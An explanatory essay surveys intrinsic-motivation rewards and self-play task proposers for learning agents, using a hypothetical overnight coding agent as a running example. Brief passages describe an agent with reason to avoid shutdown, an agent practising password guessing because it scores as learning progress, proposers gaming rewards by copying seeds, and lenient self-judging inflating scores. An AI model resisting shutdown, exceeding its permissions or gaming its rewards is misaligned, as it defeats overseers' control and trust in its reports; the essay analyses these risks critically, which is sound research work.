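Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, drop extrinsic reward altogether. They propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. On this view, an animal eats because food gives it the energy to keep moving. A path earns the return

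R = −Σ γᵗ [α ln π(a_t | s_t) + β ln p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

where π gives the probability that the agent takes an action, p gives the probability of the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α and β set the importance of varied actions and varied outcomes. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses evenly among four actions earns an average of ln 4 = 1.39 at each step, while one that always does the same thing earns 0. Unlike learning progress, this return does not fade as the agent learns.

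Researchers tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Agents lost energy at every step and died when they ran out. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms over time and went almost directly to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time, even though the researchers made it act randomly often enough to match the occupancy agent's survival. An agent that moved entirely at random died before it had seen much. An agent that maximised empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

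Noise could still attract the occupancy agent. When actions in one room had random effects, the agent spent more time there as β increased. A longer planning horizon reduced the attraction, because an agent that stayed in the noisy room could not reliably reach food.

These experiments show that purposeful behaviour can arise without a reward for food, but the designers still decided how energy worked and what counted as death. Those decisions shaped the behaviour much as a reward would have. The overnight agent has no energy to run out of. If all four tasks left it with the same options afterwards and β were 0, its best policy would be to pick each task a quarter of the time, like the version that rolls a die. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would end its future actions.

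### Estimating progress from noisy results

Learning progress seems the best of these rewards for ranking a list of tasks, because it falls to zero both for noise and for work the agent has mastered. But it is hard to measure. With the attempts in the table, B would score 0.15 if the agent had succeeded 8 times in 20 last month and 11 times in 20 this month. Even if the agent's true solve rate had not changed, chance would produce a rise or fall at least this large more than 40% of the time.

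With 100 attempts a month, the standard error of the change would fall from about 0.16 to 0.07, but 100 attempts at B would take 400 hours. Oudeyer and colleagues average about 25 of their robot's errors and compare this average with the one from 15 steps earlier. Averaging more errors reduces the effect of chance, but the agent then takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning.

The agent needs to know how much it would improve with more practice. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAGELLAN* that most methods estimate this from past progress, because nobody can measure future progress directly. A task the agent is about to master may therefore look the same as an impossible one. Systems that train a model on its own tasks sometimes instead use the solve rate itself or estimates from the training gradient.

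Forgetting is also a change in competence. Gaven and colleagues therefore use absolute learning progress, the size of the change regardless of its direction:

ALP = |current competence − earlier competence|

If a software update cut the overnight agent's solve rate on file reformatting from 0.98 to 0.70, absolute progress would be 0.28 and the agent would return to the task. Signed progress would be −0.28, which would put the task last just when the agent needed to practise it. But absolute progress counts random falls as well as random rises. If the agent solved C once in 20 attempts and then three times in the next 20, absolute progress would be 0.10, and it would be the same if the order were reversed.

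Because the estimates are uncertain, the agent shouldn't spend every night on the task with the highest score. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Gaven and colleagues treat each goal as a machine and its absolute learning progress as the payout. Their agent samples goals in proportion to estimated progress, but with some probability it picks one at random instead. That probability falls from 1 to 0.2 during training.

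At 0.2, the overnight agent would divide 80% of its selections between B and D in the ratio 0.15 to 0.02, and the other 20% equally among all four tasks. B would receive about 76% of the selections, D 14%, and A and C 5% each. The 5% for the noisy log would continue to be wasted, but without some random selections the agent would never find out that a neglected task had become learnable or that it had forgotten an old one.

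### Predicting progress over thousands of tasks

An agent with thousands of possible tasks cannot practise each one often enough to measure its progress. MAGELLAN makes the agent's language model estimate its chance of success from the wording of a goal and a description of the scene. After each attempt:

1. The system adds the goal and its result, success or failure, to a record of recent attempts.
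2. It trains the estimator to predict those results.
3. It saves the estimator's new settings alongside older ones.
4. For any goal, it takes the difference between the old and new estimates as absolute learning progress.

Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also changes the estimates for others. With such an estimator, the overnight agent could use its work on the login test to predict that it would improve at repairing the payment test, which it had never tried.

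Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN with Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, in a text game called Little-Zoo. The agent picks things up, grows plants and raises animals. It cannot raise a lion if the scene has no water, because it needs water to grow plants. Of the goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% raising herbivores and 0.1% raising carnivores.

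The main comparison used 25,000 goals, 500,000 training episodes and eight runs of each method. One alternative picked goals uniformly at random. Another estimated progress separately for each goal, using only attempts at that goal. A third averaged results over expert-defined groups, one for each kind of possible goal and one for all the impossible goals. Gaven and colleagues left out two methods that stop training to test the agent, because the tests require so many extra episodes. In a shorter experiment, they ran 2,048 test episodes per group after every 1,000 training episodes just to get reference values.

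MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. The method with expert groups learned faster, which the paper's abstract does not mention. Gaven and colleagues attribute the faster learning to exploration. When MAGELLAN picked a goal at random, it had an 80% chance of picking an impossible one and a 0.1% chance of picking a carnivore goal. The other method first picked one of five groups at random, so both chances were 20%.

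The researchers also checked the agents' estimates on goals the agents had not seen. The average gap between estimated and actual success rates was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 for the method that used expert groups, and 0.53 for the method that treated every goal separately and assumed zero competence on new ones. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with a gap of 0.30.

Another test replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores at that point, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the method with expert groups. When the agent wasn't making progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no useful estimates to carry over, and the method with expert groups found learnable goals sooner.

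Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising these results to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used small models in a controlled setting. Little-Zoo also reports success without error, but the overnight agent would have to judge for itself whether a page of documentation was good. If it became more lenient, its solve rate would rise without any learning.

### Informative tasks and useful ones

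None of these formulas includes how much the owner values a task. Using learning progress, the agent selected B, the task the owner values most, only by coincidence. If B were worth 0 and C were worth 6, the agent would still select B. It spends little time on documentation, which the owner needs, because it already does that well and has almost nothing left to learn there.

The formulas also don't include what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent starts guessing the passwords of its owner's colleagues and its success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40, its learning progress is 0.30, twice that of repairing tests. Limits on the tasks would prevent this, but a better estimate of progress would not.

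Rewards for learning also fade while routine work still needs doing. According to Baldassarre, an extrinsic motivation such as hunger goes away when the need is met and returns when the need does, while a motivation based on learning tends to go away for good once the agent has learned. For example, a project still needs weekly backups after the agent has mastered making them.

Defenders of intrinsic rewards reply that broad competence becomes useful later. Baldassarre argues that intrinsic motivations produce knowledge and skills that become useful only when the agent applies them to a user's goals. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with one who does it for a grade, and suggest that the first may be better at mathematics later. They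 add that evolution may have favoured curiosity because the skills it produces help animals survive.

Schmidhuber argues that when external rewards are rare, designers should build curiosity into an agent, since it would otherwise spend a lot of computation discovering that exploration helps. He acknowledges that his approach assumes a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and that it ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

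The experiments above support this reply only indirectly. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot learned to predict a toy faster, and MAGELLAN's agent mastered rare goals, but the researchers had built both environments around things worth learning. Edy and colleagues' Daedalus offers more direct support, since practising on self-set tasks raised its success on AppWorld. However, a language model proposed those tasks without a formula for novelty or progress. In Choi and colleagues' comparison on the same benchmark, free exploration steered towards neglected tools, which resembles a novelty reward, helped only a little.

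Baldassarre acknowledges that the delay makes intrinsic motivations difficult to evaluate, and describes a two-phase test. The agent first learns freely, then has to solve tasks that a user sets. The REAL competition applied this design to a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper. The robot played with objects without any goal or reward, then had to recreate arrangements that the organisers had chosen.

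The owner of the overnight agent could do the same on a copy of the project. One version of the agent would practise for two weeks on tasks chosen by learning progress, a second on tasks chosen at random, and a third on tasks the owner chose. All three would then attempt the same new jobs. If the first did no better than the second, choosing tasks by learning progress would have had no benefit over choosing them at random. If it did worse than the third, the owner would have to decide whether the time saved on choosing tasks justified the weaker performance.

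## Training a model to set its own tasks

Learning progress and the other intrinsic rewards rank candidate tasks that already exist. A developer can also train the language model that generates the tasks, so that it gets better at writing ones worth practising. In this training, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them, and one model often plays both roles. The tasks are exercises meant to change the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, and usually nobody uses the answers.

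Difficulty is important because of how current models learn. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, show that most existing reinforcement learning methods learn nothing from questions a model always fails or always solves. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the model attempt the same question several times. According to a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it then gives each attempt an advantage:

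advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 2 of 8 attempts succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. As a model improves, people have to keep writing harder questions for it. A proposer could write these questions instead.

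### One round of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles on small Python programs. The solver had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from examples and a short description. A round goes as follows:

1. **Propose.** The model reads some of its past tasks and writes a different one.
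2. **Filter.** Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs in two runs.
3. **Attempt.** The model switches to the role of solver and tries the task n times.
4. **Verify.** Python checks the answers, which gives the solve rate s.
5. **Reward.** The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer earns 1 − s if s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing if s is 0 or 1. A proposal that fails the filter counts as badly formatted.
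6. **Update.** The system adjusts the model using both rewards.

The system stores valid tasks as examples for later rounds, even if they earned no reward. The researchers started the process with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

After this training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.4% on average across coding and mathematics benchmarks, up from 40.2%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. It beat the best comparable model trained on human-written questions by 1.8 points. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. A version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues call for work on safer training.

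The proposer chose its tasks, but the researchers had fixed the three kinds of task and the reward. They describe the ideal reward as the expected improvement from practising a task. In practice they used 1 − s, which takes less computation but measures only difficulty.

### More attempts favour harder tasks

The reward depends on how many times the solver tries each task. Suppose attempts succeed independently with probability s. The average of one minus the observed solve rate is then 1 − s. This average includes groups with no successes at all, which occur with probability (1 − s)ⁿ and would each contribute 1. The rule pays nothing for those groups, so their contribution has to be subtracted:

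expected reward = (1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ

Groups in which every attempt succeeds contribute 0 either way. For the overnight agent's four tasks, the formula gives these values:

| Candidate task | Solve rate | Expected reward, n = 8 | Expected reward, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reformat files | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B. Repair unreliable tests | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C. Predict random noise in a log | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
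| D. Write documentation | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With 8 attempts, task B has the highest expected reward. From 14 attempts onwards, task C does, because the solver is likely to guess correctly at least once, and a single success in 32 attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.97. The expected reward is highest at a solve rate of about 26% when n = 8 and 11% when n = 32. A developer who increases n to measure difficulty more accurately therefore also pushes the proposer towards nearly impossible tasks.

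Absolute Zero's filter would usually reject C, because a program that prints one random digit gives the same output in two runs only 10% of the time. But a program that accepts only 20 inputs and scrambles them beyond recognition would pass the filter, and a solver asked for the input could only guess, with a 5% chance of success.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, use a difficulty reward that is highest at a solve rate of one half:

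difficulty reward = 1 − |2s − 1|

With many attempts, this reward is 0.90 for B, 0.36 for D, 0.10 for C and 0.04 for A, and further attempts do not raise it for C. It can still reward luck, since a yes-or-no question that the solver answers by guessing at random gets the maximum reward.

Any reward based only on the solve rate also treats equally difficult tasks as equally valuable, even if one exercises a skill the developer wants and another a useless trick. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) therefore also requires the proposer's problems to be relevant to a target problem. A third model, the guide, scores each problem, and the proposer's reward is that score multiplied by 1 − s.

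### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help the solver with a set of reference problems. The estimate uses the solver's loss, which is high when the solver gives a correct solution a low probability. The gradient of the loss is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

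Let θ stand for the solver's parameters, L_ref for its loss on the reference problems, and g for the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to the proposed task. A small training step of size η on that task changes the parameters to θ − ηg. The value of the task is the resulting fall in the reference loss:

U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

For a small step, the loss changes almost linearly, which gives

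U ≈ η (g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss and the dot denotes the inner product. The value is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because a step that helps with the task then also helps with the reference problems. The researchers divide by the lengths of both gradients, and the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

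Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (4, 3). One task has the gradient (3, 4) and another has (20, 0). Their inner products with the reference gradient are 24 and 80, so the second task would score higher by that measure. Their cosines with it are 0.96 and 0.80, so the reward, which is based on the cosine, is higher for the first task, whose gradient is shorter but better aligned.

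The derivation supports the inner product, because a longer gradient lowers the reference loss more in a single step. The case for the cosine is experimental. In one pair of runs, it was 2.3 points better on coding and 3.0 points better on mathematics over the final quarter of training, although the inner product had been ahead on mathematics for much of the run.

For the main comparison, the researchers used Absolute Zero's training loop on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set contained 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver still practised only on code. Tasks that the solver always or never solved still earned no alignment reward. The table gives average accuracy late in training.

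| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver rewarded, proposer not | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty reward for the proposer | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient reward for the proposer | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Averaged over three runs, the gradient reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but the mathematics gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The gradient reward also had an advantage on mathematics because its reference problems were mathematical, while the difficulty reward used no information about the subject.

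The second row shows a model trained without any reward for setting good tasks. It gained 8.4 points on coding and 7.5 on mathematics. Adding the difficulty reward raised the coding score by another 1.9 points and slightly lowered the mathematics score. The unrewarded version was run only once, and its proposals still changed during training because the model used the same parameters to set tasks and to solve them. Even so, most of the improvement evidently came from practising on tasks with checked answers rather than from rewarding the choice of task.

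Computing gradients also takes time, so a full run needed 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) with the gradient reward and 71 with the difficulty reward. The difficulty reward was ahead on both subjects after 40 GPU-hours, but after 69 the gradient reward led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

### Measuring progress by training a copy

A gradient predicts the effect of one small step. A more direct way to find out whether tasks are useful is to train on them and test the result. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this with a method called SOAR. A teacher model proposes problems for a student model, and its reward is the student's improvement on a separate set of hard problems:

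reward = accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice

SOAR is meant for problems on which the student has had no success to learn from. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* tested it on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The difficulty reward would give a proposer no reward for setting such problems, but SOAR can reward easier problems that prepare the student for them. Sundaram and colleagues report that the teacher could produce useful preparatory problems without being able to solve the hard ones itself. They also found that SOAR avoided the instability and loss of variety common with rewards computed from the model's own behaviour. The student's learning depended more on whether the generated problems were well posed than on whether their supplied solutions were correct.

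This measures learning progress more directly than 1 − s or a gradient, but it takes much more computation. *CompassPlay* built its own version of SOAR because no public code was available. In each step, the teacher proposed four groups of 64 problems, and the system trained four copies of the solver on each group, tested them and discarded them. Every problem in a group received the same reward, so these 16 training runs produced at most four different rewards for 256 problems. An excellent problem in a group with 63 poor ones would have earned no more than they did.

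Twenty such steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than 200 steps of CompassPlay took, and the solver finished below its starting accuracy on both coding and mathematics. This is good evidence of how much compute the method needs but weak evidence that it doesn't work. The researchers ran it once, departed from the original recipe in five ways, and tested it on broad benchmarks instead of problems the model had never solved.

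The two-phase test that Baldassarre describes works on a similar principle. For the overnight agent, it would show which set of practice tasks was better, but not which task in the set had helped.

### Copying the reference task

A reward for resembling a reference problem can lead the proposer to repeat that problem. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The solver had to prove 3,323 target theorems. The proposer, this time a separate model, saw one theorem that the solver had already proved (the seed) and wrote a new conjecture. The proposer's reward was the cosine between the gradients for the conjecture's proof and the seed's proof.

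The easiest way to produce a matching gradient was to copy the seed. Under the gradient reward, 96% of the conjectures eligible for a reward were close copies of their seeds by the 75th round of training. Under the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. An audit at round 39 standardized the names of theorems and variables and found that 77.5% of the eligible conjectures under the gradient reward were exact copies of their seeds apart from names and spacing. The verifier could not filter out these copies because a copied theorem has a valid proof.

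The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J, the overlap, is the number of distinct words and symbols the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.90 would earn 0.095, while a new conjecture with a cosine of 0.40 and an overlap of 0.30 would earn 0.28. The penalty kept copying below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. A proposer could have avoided it by renaming everything in the seed, but an audit at round 40 found only 1% exact renamings.

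With the novelty factor, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But by round 150 the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 with the novelty factor and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. Each method had only one run, so chance could explain the small differences in totals, but it is very unlikely to explain the drop in copying from 96% to under 1%.

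In the coding experiment, the proposer did not match the reference problems by copying them, because it never saw them. An owner who keeps a list of example jobs to steer an agent's practice should likewise keep the list out of the memory that the proposer reads. If the proposer has to see the list, the owner needs a check that catches near-duplicates even when the names have been changed.

### Filtering tasks before training

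The examples so far change the proposer's reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that this reward matters less than the gate, which filters self-made tasks before they enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written. With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, they admitted every response that the software could read as a task.

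They also varied the rewards. A solver rewarded for truth earned 1 if its answer matched the program's real output. A solver rewarded for agreement earned the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If 12 attempts agreed, each of the 12 earned 0.75, whether or not they were right. The proposer earned one minus the solve rate, which was measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

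The researchers ran seven combinations on Python and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations, whose programs always return a single integer. The untrained model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
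| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every version learned with the gate on and lost nearly all its ability with the gate off. The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed by converging on the same answers, whether or not they were correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns the maximum reward and every advantage is 0, so the reward cannot correct a shared mistake. Within about 200 steps, the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy had grown to almost 1, which means the attempts agreed almost perfectly on wrong answers.

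Solvers rewarded for truth failed for another reason. Without the gate, the training pool filled with Python programs that print a collection of words in an order that varies from run to run, or whose output depends on how the computer displays decimals. A solver could reason correctly about such a program and still lose the reward because the recorded output came from a different run.

Results from the artificial language, whose programs cannot have ambiguous outputs, support this explanation. In that language, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, while solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse.

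Pu and colleagues also report that without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when the proposer was rewarded against real outputs than when it was rewarded against claimed ones. They suggest that the proposer rewarded against real outputs wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could reach agreement more easily. Both versions ended near zero, and in the artificial language the version with claimed outputs finished lower, so using real outputs affected the speed of the collapse on Python more than its extent.

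### Small leaks and hidden damage

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. They used the solver rewarded for agreement and the proposer rewarded against its own claims. Letting through 5% of these programs raised the difference between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

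At 40%, the average over several kinds of question was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had lost the skill it was practising. A developer who watches only a general benchmark may therefore miss this collapse. Comparing the training reward with true answers gives an earlier warning, if the developer has some true answers.

Relaxing the gate later did not help either. When the researchers kept it strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the bad programs, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict.

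Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the solver had exhausted the older tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the difficulty of finding tasks at the right level for the solver, and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

The Python results strongly support the claim that a gate can prevent collapse under the rewards tested, but they don't show that the reward is unimportant. The gate was essential on Python because Python allows tasks without a stable answer. The artificial language rules out such tasks, and with the gate off, the choice of solver reward determined whether the model held steady or got worse. A truthful reward was enough to prevent collapse there.

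The gate and the truthful reward also both depend on running the program and recording what happens, so a developer who cannot do this reliably cannot use a good gate in place of a good reward. The seven combinations covered only a small range of proposer rewards, all based on one minus a solve rate. *CompassPlay* kept the filters fixed, changed the proposer's reward and got different results. Its Lean experiment shows that a proposer can fill training with valid but useless tasks. A sensible order is therefore to ensure that every admitted task has a stable, checkable answer, then to improve the reward for choosing among those tasks.

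A filter modelled on Absolute Zero's would often reject the job the overnight agent's owner values most, which is fixing an unreliable test. If the test passes half the time, two runs will give different results half the time, and the filter will reject the job. The agent should instead define success as 50 passes in 50 runs. A test that still fails 2% of the time would meet that condition about 36% of the time, so the agent may need more runs for important tests.

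### Tasks with several dependent steps

A solver can predict a program's output in a single answer, but to fix a failing test it may have to reproduce the fault, find its cause and change the right file. If a proposer writes such a task in one go, the task may be impossible. A reward given only for complete success also scores a failed attempt that found the cause the same as one that never opened the right file.

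In Liu and colleagues' *Explorer-Zero*, the proposer explores the environment for a limited number of steps, then declares a task and carries it out. It can mark subtasks as it completes them. The software saves the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end, and these saved states serve as the verifier. A solver then starts from the same initial state with only the task's description, and succeeds if its final changes match the proposer's.

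The solver earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and otherwise earns the fraction of subtasks it completed. For example, if the marked subtasks are reproducing a fault, finding its cause and repairing it, a solver that completes only the first two earns 2/3. Subtasks count in any order, and they still count if a later action undoes them.

To see why partial credit helps, take a group of G attempts with success probability p. With a reward only for complete success, all the attempts receive the same reward with probability

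pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is about 0.66, so about two-thirds of the groups would give the solver nothing to learn from. With partial credit, eight failed attempts receive identical rewards only if they all complete the same number of subtasks. The probability of that is the sum of q_jᴳ over all j, where q_j is the chance that a failed attempt completes exactly j subtasks. If failed attempts complete none, one or two subtasks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.004, so nearly every group would contain a difference in reward that the solver could learn from.

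The proposer earns the difficulty reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, plus small bonuses for each subtask and each kind of action it uses. The subtask bonus could encourage padding, so the system doesn't count duplicate checkpoints toward it and rejects tasks that contain them. In AppWorld, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. The researchers found that a larger share of steps contributed to the final task with subtasks than without, which suggests that the proposer was not merely adding irrelevant steps.

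The table compares *Explorer-Zero* with Self-Challenging Agents, an earlier method whose task proposer is not trained, and with reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a household, and ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of a science laboratory. The first two columns show results for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the last column shows results for one with 30 billion.

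| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Training on self-made tasks worked nearly as well as training on human-written ones only on AppWorld, but training on self-made tasks first and then human-written ones improved the final result in all three environments. The combined version also received 200 extra training steps, so some or all of the improvement may come from the longer training.

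In another comparison, the solver did better when the proposer acted in the environment before proposing tasks. When the proposer wrote tasks from a description of the environment alone, training used the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the correct result. The solver then scored only 4.8% on ScienceWorld, below the untrained model. Letting the proposer act first raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the gain to partial credit alone.

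Like Daedalus, this method needs an environment that can be reset, so the overnight agent would have to use it on a copy of the project. A matching final state shows only that the solver did what the proposer did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish whether a task is safe or appropriate.

### Tasks that no program can check

All these experiments depend on answers or states that software can compare. Yang and colleagues point out that many important tasks, such as creative writing and complex work by agents, have several good outcomes whose quality depends on context. A language model can judge these outcomes, but its score is only a proxy for what people want. If the proposer, solver and judge keep adapting to one another, their scores can rise while performance on an independent test stays flat or falls.

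Self-training without a verifier can work when answers are short. Wei and colleagues treat the solver's most common answer to a mathematics question as correct, but keep the question only if that answer is neither too common nor too rare and clearly leads the runner-up. Combined with a memory of past errors to guide new questions, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 63.4% to 72.3%, and its average on four tests of general reasoning from 33.2% to 38.8%.

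These results show that agreement does not always lead to collapse, but Wei and colleagues tested their models against known answers only after training. During training, the system could not detect a wrong answer that the solver gave consistently. Its memory marks a type of error as "mastered" when the solver's answers become consistent, even if they are wrong.

Voting is less useful for documentation, because good installation guides will all be worded differently and several bad ones may omit the same step. A judge could compare the guides' meaning, but if the same model writes and judges them, it may overlook the omission too. In *Absolute Zero*, training on code also improved results in mathematics, but both subjects have exact answers, so this doesn't show whether training would carry over to documentation.

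These methods are therefore best used to train the overnight agent on the parts of a job that it can check. It can follow an installation guide's commands on a clean machine, confirm that the program starts and test every link. These checks cannot show whether a new user would understand the guide. If the proposer's reward counted only the automatic checks, it would not encourage the proposer to set exercises in clear explanation, so the owner would have to supply them and have people judge at least some of the results.

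## Tying self-chosen tasks to an overall objective

Novelty, learning progress and difficulty are all rewards for single tasks. The owner of the overnight agent presumably wants something else, namely a project in better shape each morning, so the designer has to settle how the agent's reward relates to that objective. The simplest solution is to score each task by the objective directly:

score = solve rate × value to the owner / hours needed

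Documentation (D) then scores 0.82 × 5 / 2 = 2.05 per hour, file reformatting (A) 0.98, test repairs (B) 0.83 and noise prediction (C) 0. The table shows what the owner would gain under this rule and under the learning-based rules if the agent spent an entire eight-hour night on its top-ranked task.

| Rule | Task selected | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Owner value per hour | D | 16.4 |
| Novelty, for the first five nights | D | 16.4 |
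| Learning progress | B | 6.6 |
| One minus the solve rate, 8 attempts | B | 6.6 |
| One minus the solve rate, 32 attempts | C | 0 |
| Prediction error | C | 0 |

Novelty matches the owner's interests only because the agent has written few pages so far. The direct score is also flawed, because it ignores how tonight's practice affects later nights. Suppose 100 hours of practice would let the agent repair a test in two hours instead of four, with a solve rate of 0.9. Task B would then score 0.9 × 6 / 2 = 2.70 per hour, which is 0.65 more than documentation. The owner would lose about 1.23 per hour during the practice, or 123 in total, so the agent would need about 188 hours of later repairs to make up the loss. The agent should therefore practise if the project has a year left, but not if it has only 30 nights left, since only 140 hours would remain after the practice. Learning can serve the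 owner's objective, but a learning reward alone doesn't include the figures needed to tell when it does.

### Choosing rocks on Mars

AEGIS, a program on NASA's Mars rovers, already selects its own targets by criteria that people set. It chooses rocks for instruments to examine when a rover has reached a new place and cannot wait for instructions from Earth. According to NASA JPL, the laboratory that developed it, AEGIS works as follows:

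1. It takes a picture of the surroundings and finds the outlines of rocks.
2. It measures features such as each rock's size, shape, brightness and distance.
3. It discards unsafe or unsuitable targets.
4. It ranks the rest against a "target profile" set by the mission's scientists, then points the instrument at the best matches.

Before AEGIS, the Curiosity rover fired its laser at a preset angle during these periods. About half the shots hit soil, according to the engineer Raymond Francis in NASA JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it. For the first four years of use on Curiosity,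 NASA JPL gives rates of over 86% with AEGIS and under 20% without. By May 11, 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for a second rover, Perseverance.

These rates show that a machine can reliably apply people's criteria in places those people have never seen. They don't show that the criteria were good, since AEGIS would match a badly chosen profile just as reliably. AEGIS also has an easier job than the overnight agent, because scientists can describe the rocks they want by features visible in a picture, whereas nobody can measure the clarity of an installation guide that way. And AEGIS chooses which rock to examine, but it doesn't decide whether examining rocks is the best use of the time.

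### Searching for the best internal reward

An agent may do better on an outside measure if it pursues something other than that measure. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the search for the most useful thing to pursue the optimal reward problem. It involves two separate quantities. Fitness, F, is an outside measure of how well the agent's whole life went. The reward, r, is the number from which the agent learns. The optimal reward is the one that produces the highest expected fitness:

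r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's history when it learns from reward r, and the expectation is over the environments it might face and the chance events in each. To solve the problem by brute force, a designer tries a reward function, simulates many lifetimes of the agent, averages the fitness, and repeats this with other reward functions.

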